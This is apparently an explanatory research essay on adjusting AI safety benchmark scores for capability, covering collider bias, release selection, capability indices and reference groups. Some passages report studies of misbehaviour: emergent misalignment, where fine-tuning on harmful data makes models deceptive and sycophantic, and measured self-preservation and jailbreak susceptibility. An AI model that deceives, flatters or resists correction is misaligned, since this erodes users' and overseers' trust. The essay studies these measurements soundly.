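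Another group of researchers thinks the usual death rates have the wrong denominator. Suppose 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers are still pregnant at 30 weeks. That week, 200 of the smokers give birth and 10 of their babies die, while 50 of the non-smokers give birth and 5 of their babies die. Per birth, the death rate is 5% for smokers' babies and 10% for non-smokers' babies. But all 10,000 fetuses in each group were at risk of being born that week and dying. Dividing by that number makes the smokers' rate twice as high as the non-smokers', and the crossing disappears.

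*Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing to the timing of births. High-risk pregnancies tend to end earlier, so a larger share of their early babies are in good condition. I think this is close to the collider explanation, because in both accounts the small or early babies of smokers are a healthier mix than those of non-smokers. The disagreement between the two accounts is mostly about what to calculate instead.

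Researchers still encounter the paradox. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) examines preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that often leads doctors to deliver the baby early. When researchers separate the part of its effect on the baby's survival that comes through early birth, the remaining direct effect looks protective.

### Careful developers who look worse

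Capability could play the role of birth weight. The example that follows is an illustration, not a measurement of real models.

Let $S$ be the effort a developer puts into safety and $U$ the quality of its training data. The two are independent, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Both make the model more capable, but only the data affects its score on a particular safety test:

$$C = S + U, \qquad Y = U$$

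Data can plausibly affect both capability and safety. A developer that filters its data well removes errors, which hurt capability, and abusive text, which hurts safety. The effort might go into training the model to follow instructions, which raises capability scores but happens not to affect scores on this safety test.

Safety effort and safety scores have a correlation of zero here. Now adjust for capability. The covariance of $Y$ and $C$ is 1 and the variance of $C$ is 2, so the fitted slope is ½ and the residual is

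$$R = U - \tfrac{1}{2}(S + U) = \tfrac{1}{2}(U - S)$$

Effort now enters the adjusted score with a minus sign. The covariance of $R$ and $S$ is −½ and the standard deviation of $R$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so their correlation is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. Developers who work harder on safety get lower adjusted scores on average, although their models are exactly as safe as everyone else's.

Four more invented models show the same thing with point scores. Good data adds 20 points to both capability and safety, and high effort adds 20 points to capability only.

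| Model | Safety effort | Data | Capability | Safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | low | poor | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Beech | low | good | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Larch | high | poor | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Maple | high | good | 80 | 70 | 0 |

The average safety score is 60 at both effort levels, but the average residual is +5 for the low-effort models and −5 for the high-effort ones. Beech and Larch are equally capable for different reasons. Larch's high effort made up for its poorer data, which also lowers its safety score.

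Beech is safer than Larch, so the residuals are still a fair description, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from them that safety effort backfires.

Adding capability to the regression as a covariate fixed the problem with the residual index, but here it makes the estimate worse. The regression then compares high and low effort at exactly equal capability, as between Larch and Beech, and gives an effect of −20 points instead of −10.

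This bias can also cancel a real benefit. Suppose high effort really adds 20 points of safety, so that Larch scores 70 and Maple 90. All four models then lie on a line, so every residual is zero, and the covariate regression also estimates the effect of effort as zero.

### What the false penalty depends on

The example is extreme, because the two causes determine capability completely. A more general version is

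$$C = aS + gU + v$$

$$Y = dS + kC + hU + e$$

where $v$ is everything else that affects capability, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $e$ is everything else that affects safety. All of these terms are independent of one another and of $S$ and $U$. As before, $d$ is the direct effect of effort on safety and $k$ is the effect of capability on safety. With capability as a covariate, the coefficient of effort is

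$$d - \frac{a\,g\,h}{g^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The second term is the collider bias. It disappears if $a$, $g$ or $h$ is zero, which means that effort doesn't change capability, the data doesn't change capability, or the data affects safety only through capability. A method that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests without changing its benchmark scores would meet the first condition.

Other causes of capability shrink the bias. When $a$, $g$ and $h$ all equal 1, the bias is −1 if $\sigma^2$ is 0 and −0.25 if $\sigma^2$ is 3.

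The bias can also have the opposite sign. If $U$ is the amount of text about computer hacking in the training data, it might raise capability and lower safety, making $g$ positive and $h$ negative. Careful developers would then look better than they should, because their models would have reached the same capability with less of that text.

Residuals have a similar formula. If $V$ is the total variance of capability, $a^2 + g^2 + \sigma^2$, then regressing the residuals on effort gives

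$$d\left(1 - \frac{a^2}{V}\right) - \frac{a\,g\,h}{V}$$

The first part is the shrinkage by $1 - r^2$ that García-Berthou and Freckleton warned ecologists about, and the second is collider bias. This bias is smaller than in the covariate regression because $V$ is larger than $g^2 + \sigma^2$.

Adjusting for capability can create this bias even when safety methods are assigned to models at random. In the example, effort and data quality are independent, as they would be after random assignment, and become associated only after the adjustment. A researcher who runs such an experiment can avoid the bias by comparing the raw safety scores. Without randomization, adding a good measure of data quality to the regression would remove the bias, but outsiders rarely know much about a developer's data.

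AI researchers can't easily copy the geneticists' corrections either. Cai and colleagues could estimate the bias because they had many thousands of variants, each of which changes BMI a little, whereas Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, any two of which may differ in dozens of ways.

### Which models get released

Collider bias can also arise without adjustment, when a study includes only cases that passed some kind of selection. Cai and colleagues give the example of quitting smoking, which only people who have started smoking can do. If a genetic variant makes people less likely to start, those who have it and smoke anyway may have had other strong reasons to smoke, which could also make it harder for them to stop. The variant would then seem to make quitting harder. Using data from 312,821 people, Cai and colleagues estimated this bias for 24 variants associated with quitting and again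 found that it made very little difference.

With AI models, the selection happens when a developer decides what to release. Suppose developers build 100 models, of which half are highly capable and half are very safe, and the two qualities are unrelated, so there are 25 models of each combination. If developers release any model that is either highly capable or very safe, they drop only the 25 that are neither. Half of the 50 highly capable models on the market are then very safe, compared with all 25 of the others, because a less capable model is released only if it is very safe. Buyers would see a trade-off between capability and safety that doesn't exist among the models developers built.

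The same thing happens if developers judge models by the sum of capability and safety. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and developers release the half of their models with the highest totals, the correlation between capability and safety among the released models is about −0.47. If they release only the top tenth, it is about −0.71.

A false trade-off between capability and safety appears only when the release rule lets strength in one make up for weakness in the other. If every model must instead pass a separate minimum standard for each, and the two are unrelated among all models built, they remain unrelated among those released.

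These figures are also illustrative. To measure the actual amount of selection, researchers would need scores for the models that developers built but did not release.

Selection would also change the baseline for a capability-adjusted score. Suppose the correlation between capability and safety is 0.5 among all models, and developers release the half with the highest combined capability and safety scores. Among the released models, the correlation falls to about 0.04. A line fitted to them would be almost flat, so the residuals would be nearly the same as the raw safety scores.

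## Measuring general capability, and which safety tests follow it

Researchers can't measure a language model's general capability directly, as a zoologist can weigh an animal, so they estimate it from benchmark results. Any ability the estimate misses can end up in the residual. For their study of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues built a capability score and checked which safety test scores correlate with it. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the correlations are out of date, but the procedure is still a good place to start.

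### Building a capability score

They began with a table of scores for 26 openly available chat models on 12 benchmarks, which covered common sense, school science, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. They then standardized the scores on each benchmark.

The next step was principal component analysis. It treats each model as a point in a space with twelve dimensions, one per benchmark, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. That direction, the first principal component, gives each benchmark a weight. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results:

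$$C_i = w_1 z_{i,1} + w_2 z_{i,2} + \dots + w_{12} z_{i,12}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is model $i$'s standardized result on benchmark $j$, and the squared weights sum to 1. Benchmarks that correlate with most of the others get larger weights. With three benchmarks weighted 0.6, 0.6 and 0.53, a model with standardized results of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 scores 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.11, or about 0.8.

The real scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If the twelve weights were equal, a score of 4.85 would put a model about 1.4 standard deviations above the average on a typical benchmark.

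The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. That sounds like strong evidence for a single general ability, but it mostly restates how closely the benchmarks agree. Their average correlation with one another was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the share would be

$$\frac{1 + 11 \times 0.675}{12} \approx 0.70$$

The other 29% comes from noise and from models being better at some subjects than at others. The MATH benchmark had a correlation of only 0.62 with the capability score, compared with 0.90 for a medical exam.

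Finally, Ren and colleagues oriented every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, ranked the models on capability and on each test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings for each test. They did not calculate residuals, so the study doesn't show whether any particular model was safer than its capability would predict. The rank correlations can't show this either, because calculating a residual requires a slope, which a rank correlation doesn't give. A test on which all models score between 97% and 99% can have the same rank correlation with capability as one on which they score between 20% and 90%.

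### Which tests followed capability

The table gives the correlations for a range of tests. The last column comes from a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet trained to be chat assistants.

| Test | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
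| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering from the text, not from a stereotype | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from a stereotype | −0.37 | 0.31 |
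| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own view | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | −0.91 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.93 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure similar skills. They count correlations below 0.40 as low. By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined followed capability closely.

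Scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how a model is inclined to behave, such as the sycophancy test, did not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, and the two rows for BBQ, a social bias benchmark, show why. Capable models do well when the text contains the answer, because careful reading is enough. But the more capable chat models did slightly worse on questions the text doesn't answer, where the right response is that nobody can tell.

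Negative correlations don't worry Ren and colleagues, because a developer can pass off capability gains as safety only on tests where capability raises the score. But the amount that adjustment removes from a safety score depends on the size of the correlation, whatever its sign. If the safety and capability scores each had a reliability of 0.9, and we treat the correlations between them as ordinary correlations, the residual would have a reliability of about 0.49 for ETHICS and only 0.17 for the whole WMDP test, where the correlation is −0.89.

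With 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. An estimate of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger, because eight of the models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, and so are not independent observations, like the 298 bats in the brain data.

### Does capability explain the correlations?

Later models tend to be more capable, and their developers, who knew more by then, have usually done more safety work on them. A positive correlation between capability and safety scores among chat models might therefore reflect release dates and safety work more than capability.

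The base models offer a partial check, because developers do much of their safety work after the base model is finished. ETHICS, TruthfulQA, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge had fairly similar correlations with capability in both groups, so safety training of chat models is unlikely to be the main reason for them. (Developers could still have improved both capability and safety by choosing better text for the base models.)

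On the jailbreak test, by contrast, more capable base models did much worse, probably because they were better at producing what the prompt asked for. The correlation was much weaker among chat models, which suggests that safety training had partly removed it. On ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation changed sign between base and chat models. These correlations depend on how developers trained the models as well as on the test.

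A safety test's correlation with capability can also change over time. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 newer models on 37 kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy. Models that did well on one behaviour generally did well on the others, sycophancy included, and the overall score rose with capability. So the more capable of these models were probably less sycophantic, whereas the opposite was true in 2024. The two studies used different tests, so this isn't conclusive, but a baseline from 2024 could easily have the wrong sign today.

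Ren and colleagues expect such changes and recommend reassessing the correlations as new training techniques spread. They mainly want to know which safety problems will shrink as models get larger, so that researchers can work on the ones that won't. The objection about effort matters most here. If a safety score rises only because developers put more safety work into their best models, it may stop rising when researchers follow this advice and move to other problems.

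Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA had nearly the same correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model (0.82 and 0.83). These correlations don't separate the effect of capability from that of better safety methods, because developers were spending more on compute while they were learning more about safety. A better check would include release date as a second covariate and use small and large models from the same months to distinguish the effect of release date from that of capability.

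Anyone choosing the reference group could also influence the result. A researcher who wanted a new benchmark to look independent of capability could add several weak models that had received a lot of safety training.

Another objection is that a correlation across models doesn't show what a test measures. Ren and colleagues write that a benchmark highly correlated with general capability likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes. But suppose that models that read better also notice more scam requests, and so refuse more of them. Those refusals would be real safety behaviour even though capability caused them.

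Comparing a safety test with a version of itself that lacks the safety element is more informative, and Ren and colleagues do this in one case. GLUE is an ordinary test of language understanding, and AdvGLUE adds typos, reworded sentences and other changes designed to mislead a model. The capability correlation was 0.62 for the parts of GLUE that AdvGLUE uses and 0.66 for AdvGLUE. The attacks hardly changed which models did well, so AdvGLUE still mostly measured language understanding.

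Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capability does not necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality. A test that scored models at random would have no correlation. Even a test that measured only capability would fall below their 0.40 threshold if its reliability were under 0.16, because noise limits a score's correlation with anything to the square root of its reliability. The correlation can also be low because a test is too easy. On one test of moral choices, most of the chat models scored around 100%, which left little variation for capability to predict.

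### Choosing a baseline

The principal component has practical drawbacks as a baseline. In its basic form, it needs every model's result on every benchmark. The scores are also relative to the models in the table, so adding new models changes every model's score. Researchers have several other options.

Training compute is the simplest measure to use when a model's developer publishes the details. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Ren and colleagues could estimate this for 21 of their 26 chat models, and among base models it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the capability score. Because developers usually spend most of this compute before safety training starts, adjusting for compute doesn't remove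 gains in understanding that come from safety training. But two developers can get very different models from equal compute if one has better data or methods, and the residual includes that difference.

Using release date requires even less information. It accounts for whatever the industry learned over time, including about safety, but it assigns the same value to a tiny model and the best model released that month.

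A single knowledge test is easy to run but soon goes out of date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, combines many benchmarks because no single one covers all its models, old benchmarks become too easy, and each has its own defects. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that even averaging over the questions in one test assumes that every question is equally informative about capability.

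Item response theory, a method from educational testing, avoids several of these problems. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%.

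Models don't all have to take the same tests, because a score of 50% on a hard benchmark counts for more than 50% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They did not use dates or training compute.

The research organization Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. These units are arbitrary, but changing them wouldn't affect residuals from a straight line, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit wouldn't.

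A nonlinear change to the capability scale does change the fitted line. METR, for example, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimate predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Using hours instead of their logarithm would stretch out the top of the scale and give a different line. Time horizons also have a meaning outside AI, which is an advantage. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the choice between time horizons and Epoch's index as a trade-off, since the index can combine many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

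| Baseline | What it requires | What it leaves in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component | Every model's result on every benchmark | Skills the benchmarks omit, strengths in particular subjects |
| Training compute | Parameter and token counts | Data quality, better methods, later training |
| Release date | The date | Size, cost and skill of models from the same month |
| One knowledge test | One set of results | All other abilities, and the test's own defects |
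| Epoch's index | Results on a handful of benchmarks | Each developer's specialities |
| METR's time horizon | Runs on tasks that people have timed | Abilities unlike those the tasks require, which are mostly in software |

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and they looked at where it failed. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on coding. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies prioritize different skills. If a safety test is set in a coding environment, a difference in coding skill would show up in the residual, and readers could mistake it for a difference in safety.

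An index can also measure a model under different conditions from the safety test. *Frontier Lag* notes that Epoch uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as how long the model thinks. If the safety test gives the model little time to think, the analyst is comparing its behavior under that limit with its capability under the best settings.

The choice of index affects the rankings as well. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simple item-response model to a different collection of results and compared the ranking with Epoch's for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84. That is close agreement for most purposes, but subtracting capability magnifies the disagreement. Suppose a safety test has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two indices, and the indices have a correlation of 0.84 with each other. The two sets of residuals then have a correlation of only

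$$\frac{1 - 2(0.8)^2 + (0.8)^2 \times 0.84}{1 - (0.8)^2} \approx 0.72$$

If scores are normally distributed, changing the index would reverse the order of about a quarter of all pairs of models. *Frontier Lag* checked its results by replacing Epoch's index with one from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Two of its main results kept the same direction, although the second index covered only 55% of the papers. A check on individual model scores would have to be stricter, because a ranking can change a lot while the overall trend keeps its direction.

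*The Price of Intelligence* also finds that the error in capability estimates varies widely between models, and its method pulls the least certain estimates towards what is typical for models released at the same time. This may be sensible when a new model has results on only a few benchmarks, but it will underestimate the capability of an exceptionally capable model. If safety scores rise with capability, that model's predicted safety score will then be too low and its safety residual too high.

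The line may even change direction depending on which ability is used as the size variable. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education and found a correlation of −0.83 between safety and practical teaching skill, so using teaching skill as the size variable would give a steeply falling line. With nine models and a teaching test of only 45 items, this result is a reason for caution but is too weak to build on. Chinese models also led the safety test, especially on content that is sensitive in Chinese schools, so the correlation may partly reflect where developers work.

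### Comparing a model with itself

Researchers who want to know what a training step did can avoid most of these choices by using the model from before that step as the baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. In the original example, a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

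One possible explanation is that the training simply damaged the model. A model that has forgotten facts will give more false answers, and a judge may count them as hallucination or deception. To test this, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. They express each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

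$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of bad behaviour. An increase from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. They also measured capability with three tests, in science, mathematics and following instructions, and flagged any case in which capability fell by more than five percentage points while misalignment rose.

For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of harmful ones. The next table covers the four behaviours for which lost knowledge is the most plausible explanation. Its last two columns compare models with similar changes in capability.

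| Behaviour | Correlation with capability change | Shift after harmful answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

A negative correlation means that behaviour tended to get worse where capability fell. The link is weak even for hallucination, where capability change would account for about 7% of the variation. The comparison with good answers is stronger evidence, because the two copies differ only in the answers they learned from.

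Lost capability could still explain part of the result for one model. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest average shift, 0.57, and lost 6.7 points of capability. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much, 5.9 points, but its average shift was only 0.22. On average the other six models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability, so the study provides little evidence about training that seriously damages capability. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset.

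This design needs no fitted line or reference group. However, a buyer can't use it to determine which of two companies' models is safer, because those models don't share a starting point.

### One kind of safety or several

Even with a perfect capability score, a single adjusted safety score makes sense only if safety tests measure roughly one thing. Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether they do.

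Petrova and Burden's evidence favours a single factor. They tested their 24 models on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims expertise to get the model to drop its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 24 models, scored all the responses from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios, and Petrova and Burden report that it showed negligible bias towards Claude models.

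The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation in the 37 behaviours, compared with 7.8% for the second. Every behaviour had a positive weight on the first component except self-preservation, whose weight of −0.11 is close to zero.

Petrova and Burden asked whether this general factor measures only capability. Across the 19 models with a score on Epoch's index, the factor's correlation with the index was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%. Some of the remaining variation is noise, so not all of it would be useful in a residual.

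The factor may not reflect a single underlying property. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers could have trained for all these behaviours, which would make them rise together. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, which is consistent with some companies investing more in every area of safety. One model judged every behaviour, so any general bias in its scoring would also strengthen the factor.

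In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight widely used safety benchmarks and found that the scores varied along more than one dimension. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

They call their first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests in HarmBench also refused more in SORRY-Bench, a similar test (correlation 0.89). But these models did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, overlapped with refusal strictness, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues aren't certain whether there are two dimensions or three.

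The two studies' choice of tests probably explains much of their disagreement. Petrova and Burden gave their top score only to responses that were both helpful and appropriate, so a model that refused everything would not score well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used separate benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so the conflict between these two goals is visible in their results.

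An average can hide that conflict. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests on each of three tests but answers only 40% of harmless ones on a fourth. Another refuses 70% and answers 90%. The four-test averages are 77.5 and 75, so the stricter model scores higher. If the three refusal tests together count as much as the fourth test, the averages are 65 and 80. Adjusting either average for capability would not show which weights are right.

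Averaging safety scores can also hide their dependence on capability. In Ren and colleagues' data, the correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS and −0.89 for the whole hazardous-knowledge test. If an analyst standardized the two scores and averaged them, the slopes would almost cancel, and the combined score would appear to need no adjustment even though each half depends heavily on capability.

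A single line therefore can't fit all safety tests. In the 2024 data, the line for TruthfulQA would slope clearly upward, while the line for refusing HarmBench's plain requests would be nearly flat (correlation −0.18). It is safer to fit a separate line for each test, or for each factor if later studies confirm the factors.

Even with separate lines, we still need to look at individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on a popular set of eight questions. In 68% of pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. Combining the residuals into one adjusted number requires choosing weights, which means deciding how much a needless refusal matters compared with a lie or a harmful answer.

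## Choosing the reference group: lung function and image classifiers

Even when each safety test has its own line, someone has to choose which models to fit that line to. A different choice can move an unchanged model from above the line to below it. Doctors who test lungs have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers, and their choices affect who gets treatment and who can do certain jobs.

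### Whose lungs are normal

In the usual lung test, a patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine that measures the total volume of air and the volume in the first second. Tall people have bigger lungs, so doctors compare each result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same height, age and sex. They report the result as a percentage of the expected value or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations the result is above or below that value.

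Suppose a patient is expected to breathe out 3.0 litres in the first second, with a standard deviation of 0.4 litres among healthy people. If the patient breathes out 2.4 litres, that is 80% of the expected volume, with a z-score of −1.5. Guidelines treat z-scores above −1.645 as normal, because only 5% of healthy people score lower. If a different reference group raised the expected volume to 3.2 litres, the same breath would be 75% of the expected volume, with a z-score of −2.0, and the doctor would report a mild impairment.

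The equations that the Global Lung Function Initiative published in 2012 also took race into account. Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023), in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, explain that these equations came from data on about 74,000 people in 33 countries who had never used tobacco and had no breathing symptoms. The Black people in this group had lower lung function than White people of the same height, age and sex, so the equations predicted lower values for Black patients.

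In 2022 the initiative produced new equations from the same data without using race. It gave more weight to people from under-represented groups, according to *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023). The American Thoracic Society recommended against race-specific equations in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the new equations are weighted averages of the old race-specific ones. They are race-neutral only in that doctors no longer use a patient's race to choose an equation.

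Moffett and colleagues applied both sets of equations to the test results of 8,431 patients at one academic medical centre.

| | Black patients (2,722) | White patients (5,709) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or severity changed | 30.1% | 23.7% |
| Average change in first-second z-score | −0.43 | +0.38 |
| Restricted lungs, race-specific equations | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| Restricted lungs, race-neutral equations | 37.5% | 18.0% |
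| Now more severe | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Now less severe | 0.3% | 19.3% |

About a quarter of all the patients changed category, although their lungs had not changed. The new results still depended partly on a narrower reference group, because doctors also need the expected total lung capacity to diagnose restriction (lungs that hold too little air), and the equations for that came from White people only.

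Which baseline is better depends on why the racial difference exists. The traditional explanation was that Black people have smaller chests for their height. If that were the full explanation, race would be a crude stand-in for another aspect of body size, and adjusting for race would make some sense. *A Race-neutral Approach* tested this by adding sitting height to the equations for 6,984 people. The predictions became slightly more precise, but the racial differences remained.

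If polluted air or poor living conditions cause the difference instead, adjusting for race is over-adjustment, because it treats the damage as normal. Leaving smokers and people with symptoms out of the reference group doesn't fully solve this, since someone with mild damage may not have noticed it. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* accepts that genetic ancestry also contributes to differences in lung function but says race is not a substitute for ancestry.

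*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports on patients followed over time at a single centre. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the new equations had later lung function much like that of Black patients who were abnormal under both. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal under both. This suggests that the new categories are more accurate, at least at that centre. The new categories can still do harm, since a lower score can help a patient get treatment but also disqualify them from a job.

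*Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* advises that reference equations should ideally represent the community a laboratory serves. But if everyone in that community breathes the same dirty air, a local baseline will hide the harm. Similarly, a model compared only with others from its own developer could look normal because they all share the same fault.

### Effective robustness

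Machine learning has had a residual score since 2020 for image classifiers, which are programs that recognize what is in a picture. Researchers usually test these classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photos in 1,000 categories. Accuracy tends to drop on "shifted" images, such as sketches of the same objects or photos collected in a different way.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two classifiers. One falls from 80% on standard images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. To separate this kind of robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

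$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that a fitted line predicts from standard accuracy.

They had results from 204 models but fitted the line to only 78 of them. These were ordinary models, trained only on the standard ImageNet training set and without any technique meant to increase robustness. A score of zero therefore means a model is as robust as an ordinary ImageNet model of the same accuracy.

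Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, used Taori and colleagues' baseline data to fit a line for average accuracy on five shifted test sets:

$$\text{logit}(\text{expected shifted accuracy}) = 0.76 \times \text{logit}(\text{standard accuracy}) - 1.49$$

The logit of a proportion $p$ is $\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$, the logarithm of the odds. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet has odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.66, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 34%. If the model scores 60% on the shifted sets, its effective robustness is 26 points.

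This is the allometric equation again, with odds in place of mass. The expected odds on shifted images are 0.225 times the standard odds to the power 0.76. (It is a coincidence that this exponent is close to the 0.75 in one theory of brain size.)

Crabbé and colleagues also list the accuracies of real models. Several are versions of CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures and classifies a new picture by choosing the description that fits it best. The predictions in this table come from the equation above.

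| Model | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, trained on ImageNet | 75% | 34% | 35% | +1 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14 | 75% | 34% | 72% | +38 |
| The same CLIP after more training on ImageNet | 85% | 46% | 67% | +21 |
| CLIP trained only on ImageNet photos and captions | 25% | 9% | 9% | 0 |

Two models with the same standard accuracy differ by 37 points on the shifted images, so the residual adds information beyond standard accuracy. The last row suggests that CLIP's advantage comes from its training data and not from the use of captions, as Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022.

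More training on ImageNet lowered the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP by about 17 points. Only 5 of those points were a loss of accuracy on the shifted images. The rest came from the baseline, which is higher for a model with 85% standard accuracy.

A residual can also rise when a model gets worse. Some models in Taori and colleagues' study were trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. On a test made from video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ones with the common ResNet-50 design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same design without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes, and consider a technique useful only if it raises both measures.

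### Floors and ceilings

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, notes that a straight line through raw percentages can predict probabilities outside these limits. Suppose models with a capability of 50 refuse 80% of harmful requests and models with a capability of 80 refuse 95%. A straight line through these rates predicts that a model with a capability of 100 will refuse 105%, while a line through their logits predicts 98%.

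The logit scale stretches both ends of the accuracy range. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, because it halves the errors. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits, and because a gain at high accuracy is more progress than the same gain lower down.

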